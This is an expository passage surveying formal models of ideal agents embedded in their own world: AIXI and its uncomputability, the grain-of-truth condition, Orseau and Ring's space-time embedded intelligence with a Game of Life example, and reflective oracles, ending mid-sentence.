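# Rival formal ideals of an agent that is part of its own world

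## What AIXI assumes, and why an agent inside its world breaks the assumptions

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent has unlimited computing power, starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings, and learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. Nobody can build it, but it serves as a standard, and Hutter (2012) argued in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that practical programs should aim at it.

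AIXI sits outside the world it acts on. It sends actions in and gets observations and rewards back, and nothing else passes between the two. An agent like this is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. People, animals and computers are embedded agents, which means they are parts of the world, and the world can damage them, copy them or change how they think. Several theories disagree about what an ideal embedded reasoner would be, and AIXI is their common point of comparison.

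### The agent and its prior

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds AIXI from two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how to act when one knows the probabilities that govern the world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it.

In each cycle $t$ of the interaction, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. Nonzero rewards may be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent could get 1 for a win and 0 in every other cycle. The history $h$ is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ after each history $h$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e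 \mid ha)$ of each next percept $e$ after a history $h$ and an action $a$.

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every possible history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "universe" for a single distribution over histories, which covers the agent's actions as well as its percepts. AIXI has beliefs about environments, not universes. It chooses its own policy and never has to predict it.

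Since the agent does not know which environment it faces, it gives a starting weight to every environment in a very large class $\mathcal{M}$ and averages over them:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ percepts and actions, and the double bar separates what the environment produces from what the agent feeds into it. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. This kind of weighting is called a universal prior. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, but no environment in the class starts at zero. When a percept arrives, Bayes's rule multiplies each environment's weight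 by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, and rescales the weights.

Any universal Turing machine can be used to define AIXI's prior, but the choice matters. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter wrote the action rule in one line:

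$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program for it that serves as a deterministic environment, taking the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ and outputting a sequence of percepts. $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. The last sum runs over all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and then continue with one particular future, so it gives the weight of that future. The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect in that future. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the agent might perceive, and each max picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive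 before it. The arg max at the front returns the first action of the best plan, which is the action for the current cycle $k$. Random environments need no separate term because a weighted mixture of deterministic programs already behaves like a random environment.

For example, suppose only the current cycle counts and two programs still fit the history. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 12 bits long and does the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so left has an expected reward of 0.8 and right 0.2, and the agent goes left. If the reward turns out to be 0, the shorter program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum.

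### Degrees of uncomputability

No computer can carry out this rule, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. But uncomputability comes in degrees, and the degree determines which worlds AIXI can have a hypothesis about.

A function is computable if some program outputs its value and stops. It is lower semicomputable if some program produces a series of guesses that never fall and that converge on the value. Take the function that is 1 if a given program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. One can guess 0, run the program, and switch to 1 if it halts. The guesses end up right, but a guess of 0 never becomes certain. A function is limit computable if some program produces guesses that converge on the value, even if they rise and fall along the way and there is no way to tell how close they are. The ratio of two lower semicomputable quantities is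 typically limit computable, because the guesses for the numerator and denominator can both rise, which can move the ratio either way. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above that level and an ideal that cannot be approximated cannot guide practical work.

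AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments. This is the natural class for programs that may get stuck, because the tally of percepts a program has produced can only grow as it runs longer. A program that gets stuck leaves some probability unassigned, so the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1.

AIXI is not in this class. Leike and Hutter proved by contradiction that it is not computable. If AIXI's policy were computable, a computable environment could run a copy of it, give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy does, and give a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the prior. AIXI follows its policy, gets 0 every time, and learns to expect 0, so its estimate of its future reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) eventually falls below $w$. But this environment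 has matched every percept so far, so it still has at least its original weight, and in it a deviation would bring the maximum reward. Deviating is therefore worth at least $w$, which is more than AIXI expects from following its policy, and this contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal.

Because AIXI's policy is not computable, it is not lower semicomputable either. AIXI takes exactly one of a finite number of actions after each history. If a program could approximate from below, for each action, an indicator that equals 1 when AIXI takes that action and 0 otherwise, one could run all the approximations in parallel until one rose above 0. This would identify AIXI's action in finite time, so the policy would be computable.

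Exact AIXI is even harder to compute. Hutter had described its actions as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter corrected this. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite amount of approximation can confirm a tie. The original definition for an unlimited lifetime also counts reward only from futures that never end, and it is difficult to check whether a future never ends. A version that counts reward from every future and accepts actions within a small margin of the best is limit computable, though still not lower semicomputable.

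A world in which another AIXI's actions affect what an agent perceives is therefore not lower semicomputable either. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, AIXI's hypotheses do not include such a world. We can infer from the theorem, although it is not part of it, that even a single AIXI cannot exist in a computable world and has no hypothesis that describes a world rich enough to contain it.

### The grain of truth

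A missing hypothesis is serious because the main guarantee for Bayesian learning requires the agent's prior to give positive weight to the process that actually generates its percepts. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied this condition in game theory in 1993, named it the grain of truth.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved in 1962 what the condition buys. Write $\mu$ for the true environment, $\mu^\pi$ for the distribution over histories when policy $\pi$ acts in it, and $\xi^\pi$ for the agent's own forecast of those histories. If $\mu$ has weight $w_\mu > 0$, then $\xi^\pi$ can never give a history less than $w_\mu$ times its true probability. From this it follows, in the version that Meulemans and colleagues state, that

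$$D_\infty(\xi^\pi, \mu^\pi \mid h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1, where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ cycles and $D_\infty$ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event in the whole remaining future. The environment need not be stable or repetitive, and it may contain other agents that are themselves learning. The learning is also fast for simple worlds. The total prediction error has a bound proportional to $\log(1/w_\mu)$, and under the universal prior that means proportional to the length of the shortest program for the truth.

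The theorem concerns forecasts along the path that the agent's own policy takes. It does not guarantee good actions or correct beliefs about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why: when one wrong move can cause a permanent loss, a Bayesian agent may avoid moves it suspects are dangerous and never learn that they were safe.

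Some guarantees survive without the grain of truth assumption. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that a Bayesian mixture still predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis it contains, whatever the world is like. AIXI can therefore predict almost as well as any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world. But its weights may shift back and forth between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may get causes and hidden quantities wrong. No guarantee about the quality of its actions survives, because the existing proofs all assume that the truth is among the hypotheses.

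### Two agents that model each other

The condition is hardest to meet when the world contains other agents who reason the same way, but it can hold in small cases such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until round $t$, or until the opponent defects, and defect ever after, with $t$ unknown and possibly infinite. The best reply is to cooperate until the other's defection seems near enough, then defect for good. This reply has the same form as the rule each player expects the other to follow, so each player's prior contains the other's actual behaviour.

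Leike and colleagues report that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break the property, because the best reply no longer belongs to the class. A player who thinks the other may be playing tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after a defection, but no rule in the enlarged class does so unprompted.

Meulemans and colleagues trace what happens when the missing reply is added. Adding agent 1's best policy to the set of policies that agent 2 considers possible changes agent 2's forecast. This may change agent 2's best policy to one outside agent 1's set. Adding that policy to agent 1's set changes agent 1's best policy in turn, and the additions are not guaranteed to stop. The agents need a fixed point, a class of policies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about the class.

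Including every possible strategy does not help. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) observe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that there are too many strategies to list, so one cannot in general put a useful prior over them. The agents also cannot predict each other by running each other's programs, because player 1 would then simulate player 2 simulating player 1, without end. For two decades after Kalai and Lehrer, researchers found only small examples and several impossibility results. Work on reflective oracles (devices that answer questions about machines which may use the same device) then produced a large class with the fixed-point property.

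The difficulty arises even without a second player, because an agent whose world contains itself already has to model something as powerful as itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The map is part of the world it describes and affects how that world turns out.

### What the Cartesian picture leaves out

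Demski and Garrabrant draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. An agent in Emmy's position has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these four conditions overlap. Each removes something the AIXI rule needs.

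Take the channels. AIXI's environment is a function: put in an action, and probabilities of percepts come out. For Emmy, the action she takes is one more fact about the world, and it is unclear what it means to compare it with actions she does not take. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that understands its own program may know that it will take the ten. The probability of taking the five is then 0, and the ordinary formula for what would follow from it breaks down:

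$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{five}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and five})}{P(\text{five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice yields, takes the five if it can prove that the five yields more, and takes the ten otherwise. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent proved this statement, it would take the five, and the statement would be true. The first half would be true because the agent would get 5, and the second because logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. So the agent can show that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the agent can prove any statement for which it can show this. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five. AIXI avoids the problem because its environments take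 actions as inputs and don't assign them probabilities. The Cartesian boundary makes AIXI's comparison of actions well defined, so a theory that removes the boundary needs another way to define that comparison.

Without that boundary, it is also unclear where the agent is. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, either or both might count as "the" agent. AIXI needs no bridge rule to identify which physical events are its observations and actions, because its hypotheses are about its percepts and need not describe a physical world.

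Another problem is that an embedded agent is smaller than its world. A Bayesian agent holds each hypothesis in full and knows everything that follows from it, but an embedded agent cannot store even one complete description of its world, since the description would have to include the agent. Even if it knew the exact laws of physics and the starting state, it could not work out most of the consequences. Its uncertainty about them would be logical uncertainty, which Bayes's rule does not handle. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory can be illuminating even if no machine could run it, but they object that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent far bigger than its world. They argue that a smaller agent faces several problems that are different in kind, which approximating AIXI more closely would not solve.

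An agent made of ordinary matter can also suffer damage, lose its memory, stop working, or rebuild itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a dualist agent whose policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. This shows in the formula, which takes past actions and percepts as given and has no term for the storage that holds them. Every max for a later cycle assumes that the same rule will still be choosing actions then.

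AIXI can still learn about its body. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the state of its limbs. The robot could learn that an empty battery comes before low reward, as it would learn any other regularity, and Hutter thinks it would probably improve itself because that increases reward. But he adds that these questions are largely unexplored. The formula also places the robot's computing outside the world that contains its limbs and battery.

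### The rival theories and three test cases

Four groups of theories address these gaps. Space-time embedded intelligence, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, treats the agent as a pattern of bits inside the computation that runs the world, and defines the best agent as the best pattern to place there. Self-modeling versions of AIXI keep Bayesian learning but enlarge or rearrange the hypotheses so that the agent can predict agents as powerful as AIXI, or its own actions. Logical induction, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, by Vanessa Kosoy, replaces hypotheses about percepts with hypotheses about which computations the world runs, including the agent's own program.

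The rival ideals differ on three cases. In the first, the agent can rewrite its own program and must judge that action by what the rewritten agent would do. In the second, the agent finds evidence that something has altered its memory, so the history it reasons from may not be what happened. In the third, the agent has a description of the whole world and must work out which part of that world it is, when several parts may fit equally well.

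## Space-time embedded intelligence, in which the world computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring remove the boundary between agent and world in stages. They first combine two older standards for a good agent. They then move the agent's code and memory into its world, followed by the computation that runs the code.

### Two older standards and their merger

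One of the standards is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg derived from AIXI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give every policy $\pi$ a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. Simple environments get the most weight, as in AIXI's prior.

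The cap on total reward replaces a discount rate. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. The steady agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Somebody would have to choose a discount rate to settle such cases, whereas under the cap each environment already includes a balance between early and late reward.

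AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure. But the measure doesn't account for how much computation a policy needs, and Orseau and Ring point out that a machine built to satisfy it would compute forever and never act.

Stuart Russell's standard, bounded optimality, takes computing into account. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, explain it with tournament chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time. The perfect player exists as a mathematical function, and no program on a real computer plays like it. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program that a given machine can run. In Orseau and Ring's notation,

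$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^M} V(\pi, Q)$$

where $\Pi^M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, and $V(\pi, Q)$ is a program's average utility over a set $Q$ of possible environments. (A running program produces a policy, and Orseau and Ring use the letter $\pi$ for both.) The machine runs the program for a fixed slice of time in each cycle. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the machine takes a default action.

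Russell and Subramanian apply this to a mail sorter that must route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading addresses, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a letter arrives every 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. They compare programs instead of single actions because "it is over programs that designers have control".

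Orseau and Ring take the universal mixture of environments from Legg and the limited machine from Russell, and they let the program rewrite itself. In each cycle, program $\pi_t$ reads the latest observation and outputs an action together with the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that will run in the next cycle. It has a fixed number of computing steps and bits of memory for this. The new program may be the old one with the latest observation written into it, which gives the agent a memory. If $h$ is the history before cycle $t$, the value of continuing with $\pi_t$ is

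$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\, \pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(a, \pi_{t+1} \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha) \left[ \gamma_t \, u(hao) + V(\pi_{t+1}, hao) \right]$$

The bracket adds the utility of the current cycle to the value of continuing with the next program. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and takes the place of reward. The weight $\gamma_t$ sets how much cycle $t$ counts, and the weights sum to 1. The sums average over what the program may output and what the environment $\rho$ may send back. Finding the best starting program is an uncomputable problem, but the program itself is ordinary and runs within the machine's limits.

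This agent can rewrite itself, but nothing else can rewrite it, because $\rho$ responds to its actions and never touches its code.

### From the merged agent to the final equation

The next stage puts the agent's code and memory into the world. Orseau and Ring call the result a space-embedded agent. The program now only proposes its successor, and the environment produces the program that runs next, which may be the proposal, an altered version, or something that no longer works. Separate channels for actions and observations are unnecessary because the environment can read the agent's code and write information directly into it.

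Unlike AIXI, a space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to itself, such as its engineers installing new sensors or faster code. But a world that can read an agent's code can punish that particular agent, so no reward-seeking agent does at least as well as every other in all such worlds.

The space-embedded agent still has one unrealistic privilege. An outside device with unlimited power runs its code and delivers the result at once, so even an uncomputable rule like AIXI's would be allowed. The last stage takes the device away. In a space-time-embedded agent, the world's own dynamics do the agent's computing. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses that tape like any other working memory. A program's proposal and the world's response then merge into one step, in which the world turns the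 agent's present bits into its next bits. The final definition is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs that are at most $l$ bits long. $\Pi$ is the set of all programs, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of programs before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including step $t$. The term $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces $\pi_t$ next. Since $\rho$ covers the agent as well as its surroundings, it is a universe and not an environment, although its histories consist of programs instead of actions and percepts. Written without the recursion, the value is a weighted sum of expected utilities:

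$$V(\pi_1) = \sum_{t=2}^{\infty} \gamma_t \; \mathbb{E}_\rho\!\left[ u(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

The sum starts at 2 because the world produces $\pi_2$ and everything after it, while the designer supplies $\pi_1$.

The equation needs no time limit because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. Events continue while a program runs a long calculation, and the program's expected utility already reflects any harm from the delay.

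The length limit $l$ is needed because, when nothing is yet known about the world, the best initial program might be infinitely long. For example, a longer list of prepared responses might always be a little better. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits that programmers are ready to write. It restricts only the initial program, $\pi_1$. Later programs can be any size that the world allows, and the boundary between them and the rest of the world may disappear. From then on, $\pi_t$ is best understood as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which could be the whole of it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds that a finite world would make even the initial limit unnecessary.

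*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game that this equation can represent and Legg's measure cannot. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box and take all ten. If the agent's computing gives off too much heat, a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of all the prizes. Legg's environments respond only to an agent's actions, not to the computation that produces them, so his measure cannot account for the heat. Soares does not apply Orseau and Ring's equation to the game, but it fits without any change. A program that calculates too fast gets nothing, and one that takes a single prize gets one. A program that calculates slowly enough to stay cool gets all ten, if the hardware makes that possible.

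### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring's illustration uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines a cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours, yet a large enough grid can carry out any computation. The agent is a square block of $l$ cells, and $\pi_1$ specifies which of them are on at the start. One pattern inside the block is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the block from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one that keeps the heart intact longest, and with enough cells it might do so by learning how gliders behave and reacting to them.

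The rule of the game involves no chance, so the probabilities in $\rho$ here express uncertainty about the cells outside the block, which may start in any state.

Orseau and Ring give no numbers, but a simple case shows how the ranking works. Suppose the heart survives each step with probability $s$, and count steps from the first program that the world produces. If step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, then

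$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} s^t = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

A program with $s = 0.9$ has a value of $0.9/1.1$, or about 0.82. A program with $s = 0.99$ has a value of $0.99/1.01$, or about 0.98.

The gap is small because half of the total weight is on the first step and seven eighths is on the first three. A third program spends three steps building a shield. The heart survives each of those steps with probability 0.8, and after that nothing can harm it. The table compares the three programs under the fast weights and under slower ones, $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$, which also sum to 1.

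| Initial program | Value with weights $2^{-t}$ | Value with weights $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Survives each step with probability 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Survives each step with probability 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Builds a shield in three risky steps | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The shield builder ranks last under the fast weights and first under the slow ones. The ideal program therefore depends on how much the designer cares about the distant future, even when everyone agrees on the goal and on how the world works.

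The winning program does not have to contain the utility function or the weights. A block of cells that deflects gliders has a high value even if nothing in the block represents the heart or the goal of protecting it. The heart may also drift away from its original cells. A different utility function could count the live cells in the entire grid.

### The designer's choice

AIXI's rule contains a maximum for every future cycle, whereas Orseau and Ring's equation has only one, at the front, followed only by averages. Once the initial bits are set, the world computes everything the agent does, so Orseau and Ring attribute genuine choice to the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers. They present the equation as an exact statement of what people trying to build artificial general intelligence want to achieve.

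This ideal is for designers, because it ranks initial programs and leaves open how an agent should deliberate. In the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, for example, the equation gives the agent no way to reason about the bill it will not take. But if utility is money, the equation ranks a program that takes the ten above one that takes the five, however either program reaches its decision. Orseau and Ring do not discuss that problem, but the ranking follows directly from their definition.

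"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" claims that this approach also avoids the problem of self-reference. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation changes the world, so a full calculation would have to include itself. The equation avoids this by assigning each program a value based on what happens when the world runs it. The best program may reason about itself a great deal or not at all, depending on what works best in its world.

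The argument works for a designer who stands outside the world, like a person setting up a Game of Life grid. But Orseau and Ring acknowledge that real programmers are part of the environment, so the world's initial conditions ultimately generate the agent. This brings back two difficulties that their equation does not resolve.

One difficulty is the amount of computation needed to evaluate programs. Soares describes a predictor that considers only worlds that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Evaluating those worlds takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains it must also exceed that limit. The predictor therefore gives its own world probability zero. A designer who tried to evaluate $\rho$ by simulating whole worlds would face the same problem.

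The other difficulty concerns programs that the designers never install. If the world already determines which program they will write, then $\rho(\cdot \mid \pi_1)$ for any other program describes the consequences of something that does not happen, and the five-and-ten problem arises again, this time for the designers. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that self-reference also reappears inside the agent when it uses a framework like this to choose its own successor.

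### Whether the theory assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the theory seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. An example that is not theirs illustrates this doubt. For any program of at most $l$ bits, utility can be defined as 1 for every history that begins with that program and 0 for every other history. That program is then the ideal agent, whatever the world is like, so the equation alone rules out no such program.

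AIXI has a milder form of this weakness, since a badly chosen universal prior can make it misbehave. But once a universal machine is chosen, AIXI has a definite prior and theorems about how well that prior predicts, both of which Orseau and Ring's equation lacks.

Orseau responded to similar complaints in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some critics thought the framework was so general that it lost the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that a framework of inputs and outputs also allows for stones, which ignore their inputs and always give the same output. An artificial agent might also copy itself and spread across many computers and robots, making it hard to identify as a single entity. Other critics found the framework too hard to use. Orseau answered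 that the aim had been to get closer to reality, not to make theorems easy to prove, and blamed the difficulty on the real world rather than the framework.

This is a fair answer to the charge of difficulty but a weaker one to the charge of emptiness, because a framework can be as general as reality without helping a designer tell which programs are good. Orseau's case is stronger as a warning about when AIXI's picture fails. A Cartesian agent can predict that a falling anvil will crush its body and end its rewards. But if heat, a collision or an attacker changes the way it computes, its later choices may differ from the ones its plans assumed. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, since the loop of action and observation is no longer explicit.

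Hibbard calls the framework elegant and praises it for being able to express any way of embedding an agent and any way for the agent to change. But he objects that the equation requires the world model $\rho$, and because the framework assumes nothing about what an agent observes, it includes no method for learning $\rho$ from observations. He concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution, and proposes agents that learn a model of themselves alongside their model of the environment. Soares similarly objects that the designer has to supply a $\rho$ that already expresses the designer's beliefs about the world, so the theory explains little about how a reasoner inside a world should arrive at such beliefs.

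Orseau and Ring admitted that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, which they identify with the universe we live in. They suggested starting from a universal prior and adjusting it for everything people know that seems relevant, but they gave no procedure for the adjustment, which is most of the difficulty.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes a specific, though uncomputable, $\rho$. He replaces programs with mind-states, which encode the condition of a whole brain, and puts a universal prior on sequences of them. He then conditions this prior on the agent's present mind-state, arguing that it contains all the knowledge available to the agent. This $\rho$ suits a mind that already knows something about its world better than it suits a designer, because a newly written program may contain very little of what its designer knows,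 and conditioning on the program alone would discard the rest.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds assumptions about the world instead. As in Orseau and Ring's theory, the world simulates the agent, and the Game of Life is again an example. But the world must also be local, meaning that each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. An agent is then a finite region of this world. If its surroundings can affect it only through its input cells, it is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary agent that sees part of an infinitely large environment.

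They propose a single objective, interactivity, in place of an arbitrary utility function. An agent scores highly if its behaviour keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and they argue that any agent that stops learning falls short of what it could achieve. They note that Orseau and Ring did not consider how an agent should learn with limited capacity. Stronger assumptions can therefore produce theorems about embedded agents, which is part of what Wyeth and Hutter found missing. However, these assumptions again separate the agent's inputs from its outputs, and they prescribe one goal, whereas Orseau and Ring's equation accepts any goal.

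## AIXI variants that can model agents as powerful as themselves

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside its world but gave up the theorems about how AIXI learns. Another line of work keeps Bayesian learning and changes the hypotheses to include worlds containing agents as powerful as the learner. This is difficult because a reasoner that averages over a class of agents is usually more powerful than every agent in the class, but reflective oracles remove this obstacle.

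### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers that no ordinary program could compute. A halting oracle, for example, reveals whether an ordinary program ever stops. It would not let agents model others as powerful as themselves, because a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict another program that has one.

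Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that answers questions about programs that may use the same oracle. The programs can toss coins, so each has some probability of returning 1. A query is a pair $(M, p)$ of a program and a fraction between 0 and 1, and it asks whether $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. For programs that always stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ must obey two rules:

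$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \text{ with certainty}$$
$$P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0 \text{ with certainty}$$

$M^O$ is the program $M$ running with access to the oracle. If the probability exactly equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even for the same query.

Without this freedom at the threshold, no such oracle could exist. Consider the machine

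$$M = 1 - O(M, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

which asks whether it is more likely than not to return 1, and then does the opposite. (Programs can refer to their own code, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.) Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that $M$ returns 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ is below 1/2, $M$ returns 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires $x = 1$, which is a contradiction. If $x$ is above 1/2, $M$ returns 1 less than half the time, and the second rule requires $x = 0$, which is also a contradiction. But if $x = 1/2$, then $M$ returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rules permit a random answer. An oracle limited to definite answers would have to choose $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, and both fail.

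The odds need not be even. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives $x = 0.7$, so the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7 and the machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, which equals the threshold.

A program can still use the oracle to narrow down another program's probability to any desired precision, by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it cannot confirm that the probability equals a particular number.

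### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once, not just the liar machine. The proof that this is possible extends an idea that can be seen in a graph of the liar machine. The horizontal axis shows a guess for the probability that the machine returns 1, and the vertical axis shows the probability that results from this guess. For guesses below 1/2, the oracle answers 0 and the machine always returns 1, while for guesses above 1/2 it always returns 0. A consistent guess equals the resulting probability, so it is a point where the graph meets the diagonal. If the oracle could only give definite answers, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and miss the diagonal. Random answers at 1/2 fill the gap with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

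For the general case, Fallenstein and colleagues take two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program returns 1. They then define which revisions of the tables are permitted:

- The revised answer to $(M,p)$ is 1 if the old table gives $M$ a probability above $p$, 0 if it gives a probability below $p$, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
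- The revised probability for $M$ comes from running $M$ for one step. If the step is a coin toss, the result is the average of the old probabilities for the two programs that may follow. If it is an oracle call, the old table of answers supplies the weights.

A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted revisions. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the set of permitted revisions to be convex, meaning it contains everything between any two of its members. The proof therefore also depends on random answers, because the interval from 0 to 1 is convex but the set of just the two definite answers is not.

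The same proof covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle may treat the program's probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.8, in effect dividing the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs. AIXI's hypotheses also leave some probability unassigned when a program gets stuck, and the oracle assigns it in the same way.

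### From one query to reflective AIXI

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can make the best choice with a single query. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the utilities of the outcomes, between 0 and 1. The agent asks whether the following machine is more likely than not to return 1:

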